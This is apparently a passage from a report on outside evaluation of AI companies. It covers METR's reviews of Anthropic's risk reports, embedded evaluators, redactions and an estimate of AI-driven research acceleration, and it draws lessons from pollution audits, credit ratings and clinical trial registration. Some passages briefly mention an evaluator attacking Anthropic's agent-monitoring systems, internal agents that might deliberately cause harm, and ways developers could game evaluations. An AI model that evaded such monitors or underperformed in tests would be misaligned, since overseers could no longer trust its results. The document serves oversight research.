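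Much of the criticism was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. If a company asked 20 researchers whether a model could replace one of them and all 20 said no, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

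METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With 19 answers instead of 20, the upper limit in the example rises only to 15%, so the mistake may not have mattered much. More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it completely, an issue that came up again in November.

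METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

METR published two reviews because Anthropic was going to change its report. The original review covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one covers the changes METR expected in the public version. If METR had published only the updated review, the faults that Anthropic corrected would have gone unreported, much as a failed test does when a developer fixes the model and publishes only the last run. The corrections did not change the main finding, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the report's conclusion inadequately supported.

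Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including the staff survey and internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. For its updated review, METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### How much time and access evaluators get

METR's other projects in 2026 show how much an evaluator's conditions can vary, even at the same company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that their internal AI agents might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models and could read their written reasoning, then gave each company a private report. METR said in a summary of the project that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. According to METR's list of its publications,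 a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR worked under much tighter conditions when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, so it could run only a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which appeared in the company's system card, though METR approved the final text.

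On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines that section of the August report. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and details in response to the company's comments.

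An unused veto can still affect what an evaluator writes, because the evaluator knows it is there. Using the veto distorts the public record. If a company vetoes one review in five, the public will see only the other four, each with a truthful statement that the company made no redactions.

### The October terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He wrote, in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that the evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development and compared it to banking, where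 supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic announced the details on 15 October, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasons. The company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but some of the evidence would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing power. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. These evaluators should be experts who hold no shares in Anthropic and do not depend on it for money or operations.

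The six METR staff got company equipment and desks, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that it cannot veto what they publish.

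| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report, February to March 2026 | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Approval of any non-public evidence disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, plus answers and scores from Anthropic | Review and editing of the summary |
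| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto, and redaction of any part |
| Research-speed assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Embedded team, terms of October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Narrow redactions, no veto |

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which created the virology test that OpenAI ran on o3. Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. These evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. This matters because a bad result about biological weapons, for example, may come from a specialist such as SecureBio instead of METR.

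OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

With four evaluators, it is more likely that one will find a fault the others missed. But the agreed scope partly determines which faults they can find, so it gives the company some influence over the choice of test. A delay can also have much the same effect as a veto. If a company replaces its model every four months, a three-month delay leaves customers unaware of a fault for most of the model's time on the market. How serious this is depends on whether the evaluators can refuse a delay and whether they tell readers about any that occurred.

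Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Embedded work is hard to repeat. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark, but cannot repeat an interview with an Anthropic researcher or an analysis of confidential training data.

### Twice as fast

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company's models are improving, and how much of the increase comes from AI helping with the research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could accelerate until the people responsible for safety can't keep up.

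The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Because it began before the October terms, it is not a clean test of them. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

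The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. If the rate had gone from 10 points a year to 19, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Basis | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
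| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including non-public evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method, and METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the starting point, because Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025. In the example, if the normal earlier pace had been 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the same recent progress would give an acceleration of only 1.4.

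Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated, subjectively and with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, then on a simple reading AI's help alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

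Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls about their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result, and the experiment may fail.

METR does not seem to have set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

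### Two wordings of one estimate

The other document compared this evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to that threshold since the previous edition. The public version of the report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Journalists repeated the claim, for example in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

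The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. According to Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private report's figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

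Both versions can be true, but they differ more than they may seem to. Suppose the company's best estimate was 1.97 and its uncertainty followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. It would then have put the chance that the true figure was above two at 46%. If it lowered the best estimate to 1.8 to correct for a tendency to overestimate, the chance would still be 25%. A reader of the public sentence would have had no reason to think the chance was even close to 25%.

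This is a mild form of selective reporting. Anthropic published the side of an uncertain estimate that looked better and kept its doubts in the private version, though it did not invent a number or leave out a test. No reader of the public report could have noticed this, and an auditor of model reports would have credited the company for disclosing an estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not part of the investigation, went further. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

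Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether a company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current models. It therefore accepted the practical conclusion without conceding that its August report had been wrong. The timing suggests that METR's documents had some influence, but Anthropic might have reached the same decision without them.

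### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November documents. In the main assessment, METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included METR's analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which bears directly on how dangerous the next year might be, but readers cannot examine the reasoning behind that finding.

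Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to a competitor. If acceleration is dangerous, helping others accelerate would also increase the danger.

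A company that redacts evidence to avoid embarrassment can still say it is protecting trade secrets. It can then pass for a company with an innocent reason to redact, much as the silent managers in Dye's model can pass for managers with an innocent reason for their silence.

METR's right to talk about the redactions makes this harder. Under the approach to transparency it published on 14 October, METR may say whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The November assessment opens with such a statement. It also has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents.

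Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, that METR saw it, and which conclusions rest on it. They knew much less about the security caveats that Anthropic withheld in August. But METR did not endorse these redactions as it had those in 2025. It wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently, and one way to check would be to give a second evaluator the same documents. Mowshowitz favours a more forceful remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full report.

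### Is METR an effective check?

Bank supervisors would ask whether METR has the incentives, competence and influence for effective challenge. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in September that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. That was before Anthropic announced the October terms and METR published the November findings, but most of Gyges's objections still apply.

The most serious concern is personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's finances are not entirely separate from AI companies either. Its free tokens could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation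 programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

METR partly addresses this with its rules on donations and its policy of disclosing any conflict it cannot remove. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable finding, but it does not make the evaluator less reluctant to embarrass a friend. METR's published findings are a stronger answer. In May, it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company's public report implied it had not reached. SR 11-7 judges independence by actions and outcomes, and by that standard METR has done better than its social ties would suggest.

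There are two reasons for caution. First, in both reviews METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen METR tell a developer that a model is too dangerous to use. Second, the November finding made Anthropic's August report look worse, but investors may well be pleased to learn that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. A finding that the company's best-selling model had a serious fault would be a harder test of METR's independence and Anthropic's tolerance for bad news.

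METR's competence is the least disputed of the three. Its staff understand how evaluations go wrong, and they noticed a miscounted survey answer and a misleadingly precise sentence. Its size is a bigger problem. Gyges puts METR at about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's time.

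Half a person-year can be enough to check a specific claim. Anyone who had both versions of the August report could have compared the two sentences in an afternoon, so access mattered far more there than the number of staff. But half a person-year is far too little to discover what a company has left out of its reports. Even six people with employee-like access could follow only a small part of what thousands of employees do, and METR now has to divide its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI.

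METR differs most from a bank supervisor in its influence. It cannot delay a release, restrict a model's use or fine anyone, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Gyges expects METR's staff to understand that Anthropic can remove them if they are too critical. A bank cannot do this, because the law requires it to let examiners in.

The best reply is that expelling METR would hurt Anthropic's reputation now that METR's presence is public. Before October, few people would have noticed if Anthropic had stopped asking for reviews. If the six evaluators lost their access today, journalists, competitors and members of Congress would ask why, and they would probably suspect that METR had found something. Publicity protects METR less well against small refusals. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, giving METR slightly less each time, and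 no single refusal would attract press coverage.

Publication can influence a company, but not reliably. Anthropic revised its February report while METR was reviewing it, and declared the threshold met within a week of METR's documents. Both changes required little sacrifice from the company. OpenAI's testers were also free to voice their concerns about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway.

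Some of these weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Anthropic could guarantee METR's access for a fixed period, and METR could publish a count of the requests the company refuses. Neither would change the fact that Anthropic chose METR. A company that wanted an easier evaluator could choose one next time, and its announcement might look much the same.

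## Assigned auditors and registered trials: two reforms whose effects were measured

Anthropic chose METR to work inside the company, just as companies in most industries choose their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor. Their experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat took this choice away from polluting factories. Medicine has tried a different reform, which requires researchers to register a trial before they know its result.

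### Factories that chose their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine a factory or cut off its electricity.

Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) and an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

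Duflo and colleagues checked the audits by sending engineers to measure again at the same places. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. The engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

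### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities for two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
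4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under this system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and these auditors reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

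The factories also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report, since the board usually reserved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit.

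### Which part worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking, because every treated factory got all three from the start. The accuracy bonus began in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported in the treated group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

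They argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. To illustrate, suppose a lenient report earns an auditor $1,000 in repeat business, and an auditor caught lying loses $2,000 of future work. If there is a 20% chance that a recheck will expose the lie, lying costs $400 on average, so it still pays. Random assignment removes the $1,000, because the factory can no longer rehire a lenient auditor. The factory would then have to offer a bribe of more than $400 to make lying worthwhile, but without rechecks almost any bribe would be enough.

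The new system did nothing about factories that filed no audit. In both groups, roughly 30% did not file in a given year, although the law allowed the board to close them for it. Some said they were exempt, and the researchers suspected that those that did not file included especially dirty factories.

In 2015, Gujarat extended part of the package to the whole state. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check auditors' work. The experiment's pool came from research funds, so the statewide scheme is a more realistic test of whether factories can pay without gaining influence. But the measured results come from the original two-year experiment. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period, the people rechecking the audits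 might start colluding with the auditors.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings offer a way to isolate the effect of who pays. A rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and agencies originally sold ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

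*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

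However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, and gave earlier warning. The proposed explanation is that issuers give the agencies they hire information that the public does not have. Both findings can be true, because S&P may have been too pessimistic before 1974, or may have inflated its clients' ratings while learning more about them.

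AI developers could make the same argument for paying their evaluators, because paid evaluators often get access that academics do not. The best response is to require developers by law to give evaluators access, so that it no longer depends on the developer's goodwill.

Charging the users of a rating also causes problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what the paying investors want, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. An AI customer who has already signed a large contract may likewise prefer to hear that the model is safe.

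In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required the Securities and Exchange Commission to stop issuers of certain complex securities from choosing who rated them, unless the commission found a better alternative (U.S. Code, 2010). According to the law firm Orrick, the commission's 2012 report compared an assignment system with two other options and recommended a roundtable discussion. The commission held the roundtable in 2013 but never set up an assignment system.

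### A pool for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme for AI similar to the one in Gujarat. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and the fee would rise with the number and complexity of their systems. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose an evaluator for each system and pay them for completing agreed stages, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. If the company withheld information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not get a pass by refusing to share it.

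The funding has precedents. American drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of their products. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and the motor industry, and keeps its sponsors away from the committees that judge the research. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money. With a legal duty to pay, funding would not depend on a company's willingness to provide it.

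The proposal differs from what worked in Gujarat in two ways. First, evaluators would bid for assignments, and a committee would choose among them, perhaps rotating the work between qualified bidders. Unlike a lottery, a committee can match an evaluator's skills to the system, but companies can also lobby it. Second, an oversight body would review randomly chosen evaluations, but the fund would pay to repeat a test only when documented risks or evidence justified it. In Gujarat, every reading had the same one-in-five chance of being measured again. Repeating a randomly chosen fifth of AI evaluations would add about 20% to the cost of testing, and evaluators could not predict which of their results would be checked.

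A more modest option is to improve the existing contracts. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed minimum operating conditions (Stosz and colleagues). They cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and recusal. People should not evaluate a company if they or their close family own shares in it. These conditions would have prevented some of the worst arrangements in Gujarat, where a factory could make payment depend on a clean report. But an evaluator could meet all of them and still hope that the same developer will hire it again next year.

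Government institutes avoid this problem because taxpayers fund them, but they have other weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from changes of government, budget restrictions and public-sector salary caps. A state-funded testing institute would need the same protection. Without a legal right of access, it would also depend on developers' cooperation.

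### Simulating a captured evaluator

An evaluator can be useful to its clients without falsifying scores. Dave and colleagues simulated this in their model of the AI market by making the evaluator a company that sells services to developers. Developers could pay to submit several versions of an AI model and keep the best score. Paying also gave them early information about what would score well on new benchmarks.

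In the two runs where language models made the decisions, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened by about one point on a 100-point scale. The developer that gained the most market share, about eight percentage points on average, did so because it was well placed to use the extra submissions. It slightly reduced the share of its budget it spent on safety.

This is weak evidence, because two runs cannot establish the size of an effect and a rule that lets developers publish their best attempt tends to inflate scores by design. The simulation's results on competition were also inconsistent. The market became less concentrated in the two runs with language models, but more concentrated on average in 30 pairs of runs with fixed rules, where the change was small enough to be due to chance. The result is most useful as a reminder that it matters what else an evaluator sells.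 Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they test, much as American law already restricts what auditors can sell to their clients.

### Few evaluators, secrets and delay

The most practical objection to assignment is the shortage of evaluators. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the scheme than it could use, and 27 took part in its second year. But few people can test a frontier AI model, and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends who do. If only three organisations can judge a model's knowledge of virology, a developer will soon be assigned each of them again, and they may all think alike. Strict recusal rules would leave even fewer evaluators. The fund could pay for training and help new evaluators enter the field, but that would take years.

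Security is another difficulty. A pollution auditor who leaks a reading does little harm, whereas an AI evaluator may see unreleased models and methods worth billions of dollars. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, rooms or systems that restrict copying, and loss of official status for anyone who mishandles information. These measures are sensible, but each makes it harder for a small organisation to qualify.

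Assignment can also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months. If bidding, security checks and a dispute over a conflict of interest took five weeks, the evaluator would have less than four weeks before the next release. Assigning an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term, before anyone knows which models it will test, would avoid this delay. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An administrator could assign embedded evaluators this way too. The risk is that evaluators become friendly with their hosts, so neither side should be able to renew the term.

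### The trials that doctors did not see

Even with an assigned evaluator, a developer would run most tests itself and decide which to publish. Drug companies were in the same position, and antidepressant trials show how much they could leave out. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failures. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

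| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials a doctor would have found in the journals, 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the failed trials or journals had rejected them, but both probably happened.

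The 11 trials in the fourth column are particularly relevant to AI. The FDA had the original plans, which stated what each trial would measure and how. Some articles emphasised a more favourable result instead of the planned one. Nobody could have noticed this by comparing only the articles.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration makes such plans public. Researchers enter a trial in a database before it starts and name its primary outcome, the one result they will use to judge the treatment. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 law required many trials to post their results as well.

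Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All the later trials were registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones were.

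Other changes around 2000 may have contributed to such a large drop. Heart patients were getting better routine treatment, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the proportion of placebo-controlled trials had not changed and industry-funded trials were no more likely to succeed than others.

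The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have presented many of these trials as successes.

Free choice of outcomes probably doesn't explain all the earlier successes, though. Suppose none of the earlier treatments worked, and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome by luck. Researchers would have had to try about 33 unrelated outcomes per trial for 57% of the trials to succeed. More probably, some of the treatments worked and some of the successes came from choosing a favourable outcome. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show how many successes came from that choice. The Gujarat experiment assigned factories at random, so it provides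 much stronger evidence that its reform caused the change.

### Registered and still unreported

Requiring sponsors to post trial results on a register does not ensure that they do. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had posted results within the one-year deadline for only 41% of the trials, and at all for 64%. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

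Researchers also depart from their registered plans. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with what the researchers had said they would measure. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The register made these changes detectable, but only if someone checked the published results against it.

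Even so, reporting seems to have improved. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with three of 36 in the original study.

### What an AI developer would register

A register of AI evaluations would need at least five entries for each planned test. This table gives examples for a test of whether a model can break into computer networks.

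| Entry | Example | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its standing instructions, and whether its safeguards are on | A score from a version that customers cannot use |
| Test | 200 unpublished hacking tasks and the scoring rules | A switch to an easier test |
| Elicitation | Three prompts, full use of a computer, 50 attempts per task | A half-hearted attempt |
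| Threshold | Dangerous if the model completes 20% of the tasks | A new threshold chosen to fit the result |
| Log of runs | Every run, including repeats and abandoned ones | Publication of only the last or best run |

The entry on elicitation has no exact equivalent in medicine, and it matters most when a low score is the favourable result. If a model has a 4% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in fifty. A developer that planned fifty attempts and stopped after five failures could truthfully report that the model had failed, but a registered plan would show that the developer had stopped early.

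Some details of a test would be dangerous to publish, such as which steps of weapon-making it covers. The developer could file the full plan with a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish only the test's subject, its date and whether it had produced a result. Customers would then know that a result existed. In the earlier disclosure example, knowing this was enough to stop buyers giving a silent developer the benefit of the doubt.

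### Tests run in private first

An AI developer could get around registration by running a test secretly and registering it only after seeing a good result. A drug company can hardly do this, because a trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, whereas a developer can run a benchmark overnight without anyone outside its own staff knowing.

Gujarat's random rechecks suggest a way to find unreported AI tests. Every evaluation leaves a record on the developer's servers. An outsider with access to those records, such as an embedded evaluator, could pick a fifth of the test runs at random and check that each appears in the register. If a developer had left out five of 200 runs, the check would find at least one of them about 68% of the time, but it would find a single missing run only 20% of the time. The method therefore works better against routine hiding of results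 than against one important omission, unless the penalty for that omission is severe. It also fails if the developer can delete the records or disguise a test as ordinary use.

### Frequent releases and open-ended testing

Clinical trials take years, so a few hours of paperwork makes little difference. AI developers test new versions constantly during training, and a separate form for each would be unworkable. They could instead register a standard set of tests once, including the elicitation methods and thresholds, have software record every run, and add a new entry only when they changed the tests. An expensive test with human participants should still have its own plan.

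Exploratory testing is harder to register, because testers who try to make a model misbehave follow whatever looks promising and cannot name the fault in advance. The staff who felt that OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off were not running a planned test. A rule that counted only registered results would have given OpenAI another reason to ignore their concerns.

Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators explore beyond the planned tests, but have their reports separate those findings from the planned results. Registration should be required for advertising a favourable result, but never for reporting a fault. A claim that a model is safe is much weaker if its developer chose the test after seeing the results. But if a tester finds one conversation in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the fault exists, however many other conversations the tester tried first.

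### First attempts

Recent efforts cover parts of this. The STREAM reporting standard has a criterion on advance registration. Kalkar and colleagues want every independent evaluation to begin with a recorded plan that states the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. They also want reasons given for any later change to the plan.

The most detailed guidance is for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. Researchers use these trials to study questions such as whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, drawn partly from medicine. It warns that analysts who do not commit to a plan have many hidden choices, including the prompts, the model's settings and how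 they process the data. For a new causal claim, it sets a significance level of 0.005, which is stricter than the customary 0.05.

The guidelines also deal with problems that drug trials seldom have. The developer may update the model halfway through, so researchers should use one version throughout. People in the comparison group may also use AI anyway. Suppose 40% of participants with the model complete a dangerous task and 20% of those without it do. If half the comparison group secretly uses the model, the group's success rate rises to 30%, and the model's measured effect falls from 20 percentage points to 10. This error favours a developer that hopes to show its model is harmless, so the plan should say how researchers will check for it.

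All of this is advice, and developers can ignore it with little consequence. Medical researchers took registration seriously partly because journals would not publish their work without it. AI developers publish on their own websites, so someone else would have to enforce registration. Large customers and government purchasers are the most likely candidates, since they could refuse to consider any safety claim whose test was not registered before it began.

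## Laws on outside audits and disclosure of AI test results

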